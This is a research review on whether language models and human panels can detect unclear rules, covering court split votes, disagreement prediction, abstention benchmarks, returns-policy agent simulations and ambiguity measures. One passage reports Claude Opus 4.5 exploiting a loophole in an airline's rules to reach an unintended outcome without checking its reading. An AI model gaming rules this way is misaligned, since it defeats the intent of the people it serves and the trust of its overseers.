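*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that how to spend a fixed labeling budget depends on the purpose. Labeling more items once each may be better for comparing the overall accuracy of two systems, but finding out whether a particular case is contested takes many labels for that case. Asking one annotator to guess whether others would agree costs less, but the guess may be wrong. Many players of Turner's game about vehicles in the park thought the answers were obvious, yet gave different ones.

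### Split votes at the European Court of Human Rights

Judges are closer than crowd workers to the competent, informed readers in the definition of a contested case. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu et al., 2024) collected the votes in about 11,000 cases at the European Court of Human Rights, which decides whether states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges split on about 7% of the 17,604 allegations in these cases that a state had violated a particular article. A single judge dissented in roughly 60% of the split votes in seven-judge Chambers.

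The researchers say that the court does not reason about evidence, which suggests that most splits concern how the Convention applies rather than what happened. The other 93% of votes may still include hard cases, since judges can vote the same way on a hard case.

Xu and colleagues looked for features of a case that were associated with closer votes. Judges were slightly more divided when the accused state was a well-established democracy. They also seemed more divided when the court treated the applicant as vulnerable, a term the Convention does not define. This finding is doubtful, because the test statistic (1.89) would normally give a p-value near 0.06, not the reported 0.006. Judges were slightly less divided in cases that the court later named as important. The researchers suggest that the court prefers to highlight decisions its judges agreed on.

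They then trained LegalBERT, a small language model specialised in legal text, to predict the court's decisions from the facts. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed violations and false alarms, was 69 on unanimous votes and 54 on split votes, so contested cases were harder for the model on average. Among the split votes, though, a case's difficulty for the model was almost uncorrelated with how closely the judges had divided.

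A model is usually called calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are correct. Xu and colleagues also measured "human calibration", which requires a model to give a violation a 70% probability when 70% of the judges voted that there was one. A model can be calibrated in the usual sense without being human-calibrated. Ni and colleagues give the example of a case on which people divide 60/40. A model that predicts the majority answer with 100% confidence makes no calibration error by the usual measure, since it is right, but its confidence doesn't reflect the 40% of people who disagreed.

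The same conflict appeared with LegalBERT. The researchers applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a model's raw scores by a constant to adjust its confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 24 percentage points to 3, but the average distance from the judges' votes grew from 26 points to 37. The correction had lowered the model's confidence everywhere, including on cases where the judges were unanimous. Training the model on vote shares instead of majority decisions reduced the distance on split votes only from 41.0 points to 40.7. The test set contained just 112 split votes, and the researchers did not test any large language models. Still, a good calibration score is not enough to show that a model can detect contested cases.

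### Can models predict human disagreement?

Leonardelli and colleagues organised LeWiDi-2025, a competition to predict how people would disagree. Its four datasets covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and natural language inference. Teams could predict the proportion of annotators who chose each label, the answers of individual annotators, or both.

On irony, the best system's predictions of how annotators would split were off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with about 26 for a baseline that predicted the same typical split for every item. Individual answers were also hard to predict. The best system got 28.9% of them wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common label, and no other team did significantly better than that baseline.

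Results were much better on natural language inference, where the best system got 12.4% of individual answers wrong and the baseline got 34.5% wrong. The same four people had labelled nearly everything in this task and had written down their reasons, which the leading systems used. Examples of an annotator's past answers helped LLM-based systems a great deal, while age, gender and other demographic details added little. But every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not show whether a system can predict disagreement among people it has no record of, which a company with a new policy would need it to do.

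Ni and colleagues showed LLMs the annotators' guidelines and asked them to estimate what share of annotators would give a particular label. They then measured the correlation between the variance the models predicted and the actual variance in the annotators' labels, where 1 is a perfect match. For hate speech, the best LLM scored 0.46, while a much smaller model trained on thousands of human judgements scored 0.55. For the helpfulness of chatbot answers, the best LLM scored only 0.23 and the small model 0.02.

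On strongly disputed items, models trained to reason towards verifiably correct answers did worse than conventional chat models, beating them in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons. The researchers examined a sample of 40 items on which the two kinds of model gave different predictions. They found that the reasoning model's answers usually relied on the assumption that everyone would follow the guidelines in the same way, which rules out contested cases from the start. Step-by-step reasoning improved the conventional models, however, so the cause may be the training more than the reasoning. The reasoning models all came from the DeepSeek-R1 series of early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

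Results from 2026 are also mixed. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), which uses conformal prediction to study content moderation, reports that larger LLMs were more confident than smaller ones but further from human annotations. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), several small models answered less consistently across prompts when human coders had disagreed about a text, but a Mistral model answered more consistently. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) reports that models matched the spread of human answers less well on tasks with images than on text-only tasks.

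### When disagreement misleads

Even a perfect prediction of human disagreement would be a poor guide to which cases are contested if people disagreed for the wrong reasons. Carelessness is the easiest of these reasons to reduce. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski discarded the ratings of 14 of their 509 workers because those ratings correlated poorly with everyone else's. This is easy to do, but it could also remove people who consistently hold a reasonable minority view.

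Annotators without expertise may disagree about a case that a trained reader would find clear. Experts judge better, but they cost more and are harder to find, so a project may have only two or three per case. With so few, it is more likely to miss a real disagreement by chance.

Partisan annotators may understand a rule and still vote for the side they prefer. One check is to swap the political parties in a case, leave everything else the same, and see whether the votes change. This doubles the number of judgements and works only when the parties' identities are irrelevant to the rule. Disagreement between people of different backgrounds doesn't always come from bias. Xu and colleagues point out that judges at the European Court come from different legal traditions, which may lead them to read the same article differently in good faith.

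A mistake that everyone shares is harder to find because it produces agreement. In one of Jiang and de Marneffe's items, 97 of 100 annotators accepted a sentence that attributed a statistic to a report, although the original sentence mentioned no report. Asking annotators for reasons and having others check those reasons can expose some errors. Four annotators did this for VariErr, the inference dataset used in LeWiDi-2025. Checking their 1,933 explanations for 500 items took 7,732 further judgements, or about 15 per item. If the checkers share the mistake, they will approve it too, so someone who knows the rule well also needs to review a sample of the unanimous cases.

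## Do language models notice when a rule is unclear?

A model usually isn't told when a case is unclear. Suppose it must decide whether a returns policy lets a customer return a used pair of headphones. It may fail to notice that the policy is unclear and apply it as if the case were easy. It may notice the problem while reasoning but still give a firm verdict. Or it may notice and escalate the case to a person.

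The customer can't tell the first two apart, because both end in a confident answer. But a model that fails to notice that a rule is unclear needs a separate detector or further training, while one that notices and decides anyway may only need different instructions.

A model "notices" that a rule is unclear if something in its answer, written reasoning or internal state differs between unclear cases and clear ones, whether or not the model experiences anything. An experiment therefore needs both kinds of case to detect noticing, but the most detailed experiment on an ambiguous policy used only unclear ones.

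### How four models applied Amazon's returns policy

*DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) simulated a returns desk based on Amazon's public returns policy, which accepts most products within 30 days if they are in "original or unused condition" but does not define that condition. GPT-4.1 listed the policy's ambiguities, and two human experts checked the list. Some ambiguities came from vague terms like "unused condition", and others from how the parts of a rule fit together. For example, the policy asks for attached tags, intact seals and the original packaging, but does not say whether one missing tag rules out the return or only reduces the refund.

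A model then wrote return requests that depended on these ambiguities. In one, the customer has tested a pair of headphones for about two hours, used a wall adapter once and left a laptop cover unopened. Amazon has already warned this customer about "abuse of the return service". The researchers kept 40 tasks and combined each with 10 customer personas to make 400 scenarios. GPT-4o mini played the customer, and four models played the service agent: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

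Nobody told the agent that the policy was ambiguous. It could ask the customer questions and look up the order. Each conversation ended in one of seven outcomes: a full refund, a partial refund, a gift card, a replacement, a refusal, escalation to a human, or the customer giving up.

All four models reached the same outcome in 4.2% of scenarios and four different outcomes in 13.3%. In the other 82.4%, some but not all of the models agreed. But unanimity is as demanding a test for models as for annotators. If four models each had an independent 70% chance of choosing a particular outcome, they would all choose it only 24% of the time.

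The researchers also ran each model three times on 98 of the scenarios and counted how often two runs gave the same outcome. These figures compare two runs at a time, so they are not directly comparable to the 4.2%, which covers four models. The table shows only pairwise figures, all for the same 98 scenarios.

| Runs compared | Share of pairs with the same outcome |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with itself | 69.5% |
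| Qwen3.6 with itself | 46.7% |
| GPT-5 with itself | 34.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b with itself | 28.6% |
| GPT-4.1 with Qwen3.6 | 41.7% |
| GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 | 21.1% |

On average, two runs of the same model matched 44.7% of the time, compared with 26.7% for models from different companies. But for every model except GPT-4.1, two runs of the same model were more likely to differ than to match.

Some of this instability comes from the test setup rather than from how the models read the policy. The simulated customer's replies varied from run to run, and the customer held back some facts until the agent asked, so two runs could end with different information. The researchers also selected for unstable tasks. They ran 60 candidate tasks three times each and kept 40, of which 35 had produced different outcomes across runs. The measured instability also depends on how outcomes are labeled. In an airline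 version with 100 scenarios, GPT-5 changed its outcome across three runs in 46 of them, but in only 23 after the researchers merged labels with nearly the same meaning.

Still, human experts also found the tasks open to more than one outcome. For 10 of the tasks, they marked every outcome that an agent might plausibly choose. They found 4.1 per task on average, and disagreed about at least one outcome on nine of the ten.

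These results show that models resolve the same unclear policy differently, but not whether any of them noticed that it was unclear. A sample record in *DRIP-R* lists the return of a mirror and a foundation as refused because they "do not meet the original-condition policy". Nothing in the record indicates that the policy leaves this condition undefined. If the items' condition was debatable, this is an example of what Gur-Arieh and colleagues call ambiguity collapse. The *DRIP-R* researchers asked human annotators, for a small set of conversations, whether the agent had used discretion because the policy was unclear, but their comparison of the four models does not include that measure.

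### Failing to notice

A model could be uncertain about a case without its answer showing it. One way to check is to look at the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. If people are evenly divided over a case and the model's uncertainty reflects this, its probabilities for "yes" and "no" should be close together.

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with 138 insurance scenarios. Each described a loss and gave the wording of a policy, and about 30 Americans per scenario had already judged whether the policy covered the loss. The researchers put the scenarios to 15 models, using nine forms of the question. They subtracted each model's probability for "not covered" from its probability for "covered" and tested how well the difference predicted the share of people who had answered "covered".

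GPT-4 did best, with probabilities that accounted for 60% of the variation in people's answers (an R² of 0.60). Meta's Llama-70B-Instruct reached 0.52, and no other model exceeded 0.27. GPT-4 and Llama both got these results with a plain yes-or-no question. When the question contained a negation, Llama's correlation with human opinion sometimes reversed, so that it gave "covered" a higher probability when fewer people chose that answer.

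Even 0.60 is weak evidence that GPT-4 detected which cases divide people, because a model can get much of that score by getting the direction right on one-sided cases. GPT-4's probabilities were also too extreme. The line that best fits its results has a slope of 0.26 and predicts an even split among people when the difference in the model's probabilities is −0.25. If GPT-4 puts all its probability on "not covered", the difference is −1, and the line predicts that about 30% of people (0.5 − 0.26 × 0.75) would still answer "covered".

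These were older models, and most had little training beyond predicting text and following instructions. Purushothama and colleagues also warn against treating such probabilities as a model's confidence that it is right. People could answer "can't decide", but the models had to choose between two answers, so the experiment does not show whether a model would have declined to choose if allowed.

A model may also fail to notice a conflict because it has found only one of the conflicting rules. *When AI Should Refuse to Decide* (Nanda, Marcos and Veiga, 2026) discusses three overlapping treaties that regulate the use of genetic material from the sea and sometimes lead to different answers. For instance, one requires users to share benefits with communities whose traditional knowledge they relied on, but does not apply to material from the high seas. Another covers the high seas but does not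 settle how it relates to that duty. The article argues that a lawyer would answer "it depends" and explain on what, while an LLM would choose one reading and present it as settled law.

Nanda and colleagues did not measure how often models draw single conclusions from unsettled law. The experiment they cite tested whether four models could find the relevant provisions for 15 legal questions in a database of 377 provisions. Of the provisions the best model selected, 77% were relevant, but it found only 53% of all the relevant ones. It mainly missed benefit-sharing duties that depend on several overlapping conditions, which is where the treaties interact most. Missing such provisions could lead a model to draw a single conclusion when the law is unsettled, but the experiment doesn't show that models do this.

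### Noticing and deciding anyway

The best evidence that models can notice a problem and still give a firm answer comes from questions with missing information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much of a drug to give when the prescription is 5 milligrams per kilogram, which nobody can answer without the dog's weight. The benchmark combines 20 datasets of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions lack facts, some leave the user's intention unclear, and some depend on personal opinion. For several maths and science datasets, the researchers copied answerable questions and deleted everything before the final sentence of each copy, so many unanswerable questions had an answerable counterpart.

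They counted a response as abstention if it declined to answer, expressed uncertainty, asked for clarification or pointed out what was missing. This is broader than the definition used above, which treats asking a question as a separate option. A small language model sorted the responses, and it correctly sorted 88% of those that people had checked.

The 20 models included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. When they abstained, they usually had good reason to, but they often answered questions they should have declined. They abstained on nearly all the unanswerable questions in one dataset about things nobody knows, but on almost none in MediQ, a set of medical questions. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones.

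Training models to reason step by step made the problem worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the conventional models they were built from, and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. The reasoning models often invented the missing information. Letting one of them reason at greater length made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. This fits Ni and colleagues' finding that models trained to reason towards verifiable answers were worse at predicting human disagreement.

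The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning but then gave a definite answer. Some of that uncertainty may have been habit, though. When the researchers counted doubts in the reasoning as abstention, they got more false alarms on answerable questions, especially with s1, a model whose training encouraged it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) goes further and reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones.

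When Kirichenko and colleagues added a system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question) describing when to abstain, both kinds of model abstained more often, but not significantly more on questions they should have answered. If the models could not distinguish those questions at all from ones that called for abstaining, the prompt should have made them abstain more on both. Some of their failures therefore seem to come from a habit of answering, which a company could partly correct in its instructions. However, the researchers doubt that a prompt would make models better at reasoning about uncertainty. All of these models predate 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

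It is also uncertain how far these results apply to unclear rules. A model cannot complete a sum with a missing number without making one up, but it can always decide whether a pair of headphones is "unused" by settling on a meaning for the word. Models may therefore find an undefined term harder to notice than a missing fact.

Borkakoty and colleagues do mention a case involving a written policy. In another benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 acted as an airline's booking agent and found a loophole in the airline's rules. It used the loophole to reach an outcome that the rules technically allowed but the benchmark's designers had not intended, without asking anyone whether its reading of the rules was acceptable.

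### Noticing and escalating

The four models in *DRIP-R* escalated 16% of their cases overall, though every case was supposed to be unclear. The paper doesn't give separate rates for each model, and some escalations may not have come from noticing an unclear clause. In the other cases, the models settled the return themselves or the customer gave up. Whether 16% is too low depends on how burdensome escalation is and how much harm mistakes cause. Escalation and a full refund were the two outcomes that the human annotators most often agreed were plausible, so an agent that granted the refund wasn't necessarily wrong.

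A model may also escalate for reasons unrelated to the rule. The researchers gave each agent one of five personalities, from "direct", which applied the policy strictly, to "very helpful", which could bend small rules to please the customer. With every model, direct agents refused the most returns and very helpful agents the fewest. Depending on the model, full refunds, partial refunds or escalations replaced the refusals. Some escalations may therefore have been a way to avoid refusing a return.

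Clear cases would help to separate these explanations. A model that escalated 16% of unclear cases but only 2% of otherwise similar clear ones would be responding to the lack of clarity, whereas one that escalated 16% of both would not. DRIP-R has no clear cases to compare. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which tests how far arguments sway models acting as judges, also uses only hard legal questions, defined as those on which competent experts are likely to disagree.

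*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses such controls in mathematics. It pairs unanswerable school problems with answerable ones of similar difficulty, so a model can't do well by giving up whenever a problem looks hard. An equivalent test for rules would keep the customer and the headphones the same and change only the policy, perhaps by defining "unused" as "never switched on".

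Borkakoty and colleagues came close to running this test. They rewrote Amazon's policy to remove its ambiguities, and a judge model's ratings of the agents improved in 14 of 16 comparisons. But the ratings covered things like conversation quality and how well the agent followed the policy. They did not report whether the models escalated fewer cases once the policy was clear.

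## Can disagreement among sampled interpretations detect an unclear rule?

A model that gives a firm verdict on an unclear case may give a different one if asked again. GPT-5 reached the same outcome in only about a third of paired runs on the returns policy in *DRIP-R*. A developer who can't rely on a model to point out an unclear rule could collect several verdicts on the same case and measure how much they vary. This requires more calls to a model, but no human labels or access to the model's internals.

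### Asking the same question several times

This approach grew out of attempts to catch models making things up. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) looked for "confabulations", claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked repeatedly for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one.

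The researchers ask the model the same question ten times and group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. They then calculate the entropy of the groups, which measures how widely the answers are spread. In the simplest version, if a share *pᵢ* of the answers falls in group *i*, the entropy in bits is −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*. The entropy is zero if all ten answers have the same meaning and 1 bit if they split evenly between two meanings.

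The grouping matters because a model may consistently give the same answer but phrase it in ten ways. Farquhar and colleagues tested how well entropy separated wrong answers from right ones across 30 combinations of models and tasks. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, meaning a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Entropy over exact wordings had an AUROC of 0.691.

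Grouping the answers also takes judgement. In one of their examples, the method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups and so wrongly indicated a confabulation. Similarly, when a model applies a returns policy, somebody must decide whether a refund minus a fee is the same outcome as a partial refund. This problem disappears if the model can only answer yes or no.

A more serious limit is that repeated sampling detects an unclear rule only when the particular model's reading varies between samples. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not help when a model is consistently wrong. Similarly, if a model always picks the same one of two reasonable readings, the entropy is zero, however unclear the rule is.

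### A panel of interpreters

One remedy is to use interpreters that read the rule in different ways. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) measures a rule's ambiguity in a given scenario as the entropy of the verdicts from a set of "reasonable interpreters". To count as reasonable, a way of reading must rely on the rule's text, have legal or practical support, and be free of contradictions.

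They built two kinds of panel. One was five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The other was a single Qwen model that judged each scenario twelve times, using a different interpretive strategy adapted from American law each time. The "narrow" strategy follows the rule's wording closely and the "broad" one follows its purpose, so this panel should split over Fuller's truck on a pedestal.

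He and colleagues turned 56 principles from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into standalone rules, and asked the five models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with them. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. The figure was over 85% for two rules, one requiring a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality" and the other requiring it to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

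This does not mean that a third of the constitution is unclear in most conversations. Unanimity is as demanding a test here as it was for the human annotators, and five judges who each err independently 13% of the time will fail to agree unanimously in about half of all cases. Some rules may also have had little to do with the conversations. If a user asks for help with a spreadsheet, it is hard to say whether a correct formula "clearly recognizes" a right to equality. He and colleagues point out that training on a constitution includes no explicit check that a principle applies to the situation.

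### Averaging over cases and readers

In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) score a whole rule by trying it on many cases. For their measure, DELTA, each reader says whether the rule permits each case and, separately, whether the rule prohibits it. The reader's verdict is 1 if they think the rule only permits the case, 0 if they think it only prohibits the case, and 0.5 if they think it does neither or both. The paper's example is a student who uses AI to quiz herself when the rule says only that students cannot use AI for homework.

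If *x* is the average verdict on a case, the case's score is 4*x*(1 − *x*). When every reader gives a firm verdict, this is the variance described earlier for human annotators, multiplied by four so that it runs from 0 to 1. The rule's DELTA score is the average of the case scores.

The case score is exactly the sum of doubt within readers and disagreement between them. Doubt within readers is the average of the term 4*xₖ*(1 − *xₖ*), where *xₖ* is the verdict of reader *k*. This term is 0 for a reader who gives a firm verdict and 1 for a reader at 0.5. Disagreement between readers is four times the variance of their verdicts.

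Suppose nine of twelve interpreters say a skateboard may enter the park and three say it may not. Then *x* is 0.75, and the DELTA score is 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75. The entropy is −(0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25), or 0.81 bits. The table compares this panel with three others, and its entropy column counts "undecided" as a third possible verdict.

| Verdicts of twelve interpreters | Entropy (bits) | DELTA case score | Doubt within readers | Disagreement between readers |
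|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 yes, 3 no | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 6 yes, 6 no | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 12 undecided | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 yes, 6 undecided | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

When every reader gives a firm yes or no, the two formulas rank cases in the same order, so it makes little difference which one a developer uses. They can give different results when readers are undecided. If twelve readers all say they cannot tell, they agree perfectly, so the entropy is zero, just as it is for a clear case like the family car. DELTA gives the case its maximum score, the same as for an even split, but attributes the whole score to individual readers' doubt.

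DELTA has the opposite weakness with irrelevant rules. A rule about library fines neither permits nor prohibits a skateboard in the park, so every reader would answer 0.5 and the rule would get the highest possible score. The measure is therefore useful only for cases the rule might plausibly govern.

### How closely simulated readers match people

Polling people about every rule would be slow and expensive, so Dong and colleagues also built LLM-DELTA, which simulates the readers. GPT-5 invents pairs of opposed stakeholders, such as a university administrator and a student activist. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, writes a paragraph about each stakeholder's values and judges the cases from that stakeholder's point of view. GPT-5 can also write the cases by looking for situations that comply with one version of a policy and violate another.

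To test the simulation, Dong and colleagues wrote 20 university policies on free speech, ranging from platitudes about a welcoming environment to precise legal tests, and paraphrased 20 real campus controversies. Thirty American adults, balanced between Republicans, Democrats and independents, judged the controversies under each policy. LLM-DELTA's ranking of the policies correlated with the ranking by human disagreement at 0.48.

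That is a moderate correlation from a small sample. By the usual approximation, an observed correlation of 0.48 across 20 policies is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.76. The published confidence interval doesn't capture this uncertainty, because the researchers calculated it by resampling the people and not the policies. The correlation also uses average scores for whole policies, so it doesn't show whether the score picks out the right cases to escalate under a single policy.

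Asking a model to rate a policy's ambiguity from 1 to 7 worked less well. The ratings correlated only weakly with human disagreement, even when the prompt told the model to imagine plausible cases and people who would disagree about them. Dong and colleagues then constructed 20 policies modelled on Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. They designed half to produce agreement among the simulated readers and half to produce disagreement, regardless of what the wording suggested. LLM-DELTA separated the two halves perfectly, while the direct ratings ranked the policies in nearly the reverse of the correct order.

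They acknowledge designing that set to defeat direct ratings, and no human readers judged it. It shows that a decisive tone can mislead a model that looks only at the wording, but not how often real policies have a misleadingly decisive tone. The result for the free speech policies is better evidence that working through cases works better than asking for an overall impression.

### Finding open texture in the text alone

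Some researchers use models to mark the unclear words in a rule before any case arises. In *Identifying open-texture in regulations using LLMs*, Guitton, Gubelmann and colleagues (2025) had two models pick out vague, ambiguous, underspecified or abstract terms in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. Twelve annotators assessed the results. GPT-3.5 Turbo had an F1 score of 0.84, and Llama 2 70B scored 0.67.

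Both models are now old, so newer ones may do better. But it is unclear what a higher score would mean, because agreement among the annotators about which terms were open-textured was low, as earlier research had also found. The annotators were also assessing the models' output, which is an easier standard for the models to meet than matching a list the annotators had drawn up independently.

Marking open-textured terms can help someone drafting a rule, but it does little to identify which individual cases are unclear. The rule against vehicles in the park clearly covers a family car, even though "vehicle" is open-textured. If a system escalated every case whose rule contained an open-textured term, it would escalate nearly everything, because on Hart's account nearly every general term has a penumbra of unclear cases.

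### Tests against real disputes

A detector would be more convincing if it could predict which rules people later argue about. Prediction markets make it possible to test this. People trade contracts that pay out if some event happens, and each contract has a written rule for deciding whether it did. On Polymarket, one of the largest of these markets, anyone can challenge a proposed outcome by putting up money, and if the dispute persists, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on it.

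*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes a contract on whether President Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine would wear a suit before July 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others said it wasn't one because the pieces didn't match or he wore no tie. The contract didn't define "suit", and more than $200 million had been traded on it. A vote settled the contract as "No", and many traders were furious.

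Hall and Paschal (2026), in *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?*, tried to predict such disputes from the contracts' wording. They listed ten kinds of flaw, such as a vague central question or a missing source for the result, and had GPT-4.1 grade each flaw from 0 to 3 in 10,000 contracts from Polymarket and its rival Kalshi. A statistical model then learned from past disputes which grades predicted a dispute. Given one disputed and one undisputed contract, neither used in training, it picked out the disputed one about three times in four (an AUC, also called AUROC, of roughly 0.75).

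Hall and Paschal worry that GPT-4.1 may have graded some contracts harshly because it had been exposed to information about the disputes. They plan to rule this out by grading contracts that have not yet been settled. They also note that events that are hard to judge may be hard to write rules for, so a better-worded contract might have ended in a dispute anyway.

Wen and colleagues got a much more negative result. They gave four LLMs the rules of 549 disputed and 549 undisputed Polymarket contracts, along with twelve worked examples, and asked which would be disputed. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57% of the time. GPT-4o was right 40% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from events outside the text, such as conflicting news reports and late confirmation.

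The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, that these models could not detect the risk when asked directly. Hall and Paschal found a signal in the wording by breaking clarity into ten specific questions and using many past disputes to weight each one. DELTA's structured procedure also did better than a direct question.

*What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026), a third study with far more data, covers 529,408 Polymarket contracts. Traders had disputed 1,634 of them, or 0.31%. The study's model predicted disputes from a contract's wording, topic and other details available at listing, with an AUC of 0.78.

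That score would be hard to use in practice. If Polymarket had reviewed the riskiest 5% of these contracts, its staff would have read about 26,500 and caught 27.4% of the disputes, or roughly 450. Only about one reviewed contract in 59 would have ended in a dispute. A score that is good at comparing pairs can still produce mostly false alarms when what it is meant to detect is rare. Hall and Paschal's sample contained extra disputed contracts, so this problem doesn't show up in their figures.

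Mahrous and Di Pietro also compared each disputed contract with up to four undisputed ones on the same topic, from the same quarter and with the same type of source. Each extra school grade of reading difficulty was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute. Contracts with any clause about edge cases, such as a postponement or a tie, had 3.8 times the odds of those without one. Among contracts with such clauses, though, those that covered more contingencies had lower odds. The researchers' explanation is that people write these clauses when they expect trouble. If so, a detector would be wrong to treat the presence of such a clause as a sign of careful drafting.

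Disputes are an imperfect test of whether a rule is clear. Polymarket's contracts on whether a cryptocurrency would rise or fall within 15 minutes leave little to interpret, yet traders disputed 0.40% of them, more than the overall average. Some of those disputes must have had causes other than an unclear rule. And many unclear rules never lead to a dispute because no difficult case comes up. If Zelenskyy had worn a tracksuit until July, nobody would have noticed that the contract failed to define "suit".

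### Panels that agree for the wrong reasons

A panel of models will miss an unclear case if its members all favour the same kind of reading. All five models in He and colleagues' panel favoured broad readings when they had no instructions. For the rule that a response must "minimize existential risks for humanity", the broad reading dominated entirely, even in conversations where a narrow reading would have given the opposite verdict. The five models would tend to agree there, and a developer who saw only their agreement would think the rule was clear.

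Adding more readers from the same source does not solve this. Dong and colleagues found that the ranking of policies stabilized quickly as they added simulated readers and cases. But they drew both from a fixed pool that the same models had generated, so the stable ranking shows only that a small part of the pool resembles the whole. He and colleagues report that four of their twelve strategies often accounted for most of the variation in verdicts. A 9–3 split among the twelve may therefore be much weaker evidence than the same split among twelve independent opinions.

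### Panels that reflect the prompt

Developers can make a panel disagree more by telling its members to be different. When Dong and colleagues only told a model to adopt an identity, the answers were too similar, so they added the paragraph about each stakeholder's values. This may well have made the simulation more realistic, but it also means that the amount of disagreement depends partly on how vividly the prompt describes the administrator and the activist. Partly for this reason, Dong and colleagues say that DELTA scores can only be used to compare rules tested with the same cases and readers.

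Simulated stakeholders may also be as partisan as human annotators, and disagree about a clear policy because they want different results.

The choice of interpreters can raise or lower the score. If a developer removes six of the nine interpreters who said yes to the skateboard, the 9–3 split becomes 3–3 and the entropy rises from 0.81 bits to 1. A narrower set of strategies can therefore have higher entropy than the full set, although He and colleagues argue that it cannot. In their experiments, giving all five models the same strategy usually reduced disagreement, though not for every rule and strategy.

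Whether that reduction is an improvement depends on who chose the strategy. If the park's council says that keepers must follow the wording, that instruction becomes part of the rule, and some doubtful cases become clear. If an engineer picks a strategy because it makes the verdicts more consistent, the council still hasn't decided how the rule applies to the doubtful cases, and the detector can no longer reveal this.

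### Verdicts that change on clear cases

Sampling can detect unclear cases only if verdicts vary more on them than on clear ones. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested this with models that judge whether an AI agent has behaved safely under a written policy. They reworded the policy without changing its meaning, for instance by moving exceptions to the front, and required three annotators to agree that each rewording was equivalent. They counted how often a judge's verdict changed and subtracted how often it changed when they ran the judge again on the original policy.

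The cases came from a benchmark in which people labelled each agent's behaviour under a strict and a lenient standard. Weng and colleagues called a case clear if the two labels matched and ambiguous if they differed.

| Judge | Extra changes on clear cases | Extra changes on ambiguous cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.7% | 3.3% |
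| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.5% | 25.9% |

The Gemini figures are high because they count unreadable answers as changes. Without those answers, Gemini's figure for clear cases is about 6.5%. The difference between clear and ambiguous cases is small for every judge, and DeepSeek's figure is higher for clear cases than for ambiguous ones.

Such small differences are of little use when most cases are clear, and only about 10% of the cases in the full benchmark were ambiguous. In a set of 1,000 cases with that proportion, rewording the policy would produce extra changes in GPT-5.4 mini's verdict on about 24 clear cases and 4 ambiguous ones, so escalating those cases would send people mostly clear ones.

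Three of the judges in this test saw only 50 ambiguous cases each, too few to rule out a moderate difference. The figures also exclude variation from repeating the identical question, so they are evidence against using rewording to detect unclear cases, but not direct evidence against semantic entropy. Finally, a case whose label changes between a strict and a lenient standard is not quite the same as a case on which informed readers of a single policy disagree.

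A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did better. Rewording the policy changed its verdicts no more often than asking again did. But 31% of the changes under the rewordings were on clear cases where the new wording meant the same as the old, so a changed verdict was still a poor sign that the policy was unclear.

Weng and colleagues also found that different judges changed their verdicts on different cases. For any two of the four smaller models, both changed their verdicts on fewer than a fifth of the cases where at least one did. So a lone dissent in a mixed panel may come from one model's reaction to the wording. Requiring at least two dissenters would remove much of this noise but, as with human annotators, would also miss some unclear cases.

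## Is the model ignorant, or is the rule unclear?

Suppose a park bans vehicles and a visitor asks its assistant whether she may bring a bakfiets. A model that has not learned the word may output yes half the time and no the other half. A model that has learned that a bakfiets is a Dutch cargo bicycle may do the same, because the rule doesn't make clear whether bicycles count as vehicles. The entropy score would be the same in both cases, so it can't show whether to give the model a definition or ask the council for a ruling.

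The right response therefore depends both on whether the model is sure and on whether the rule settles the case.

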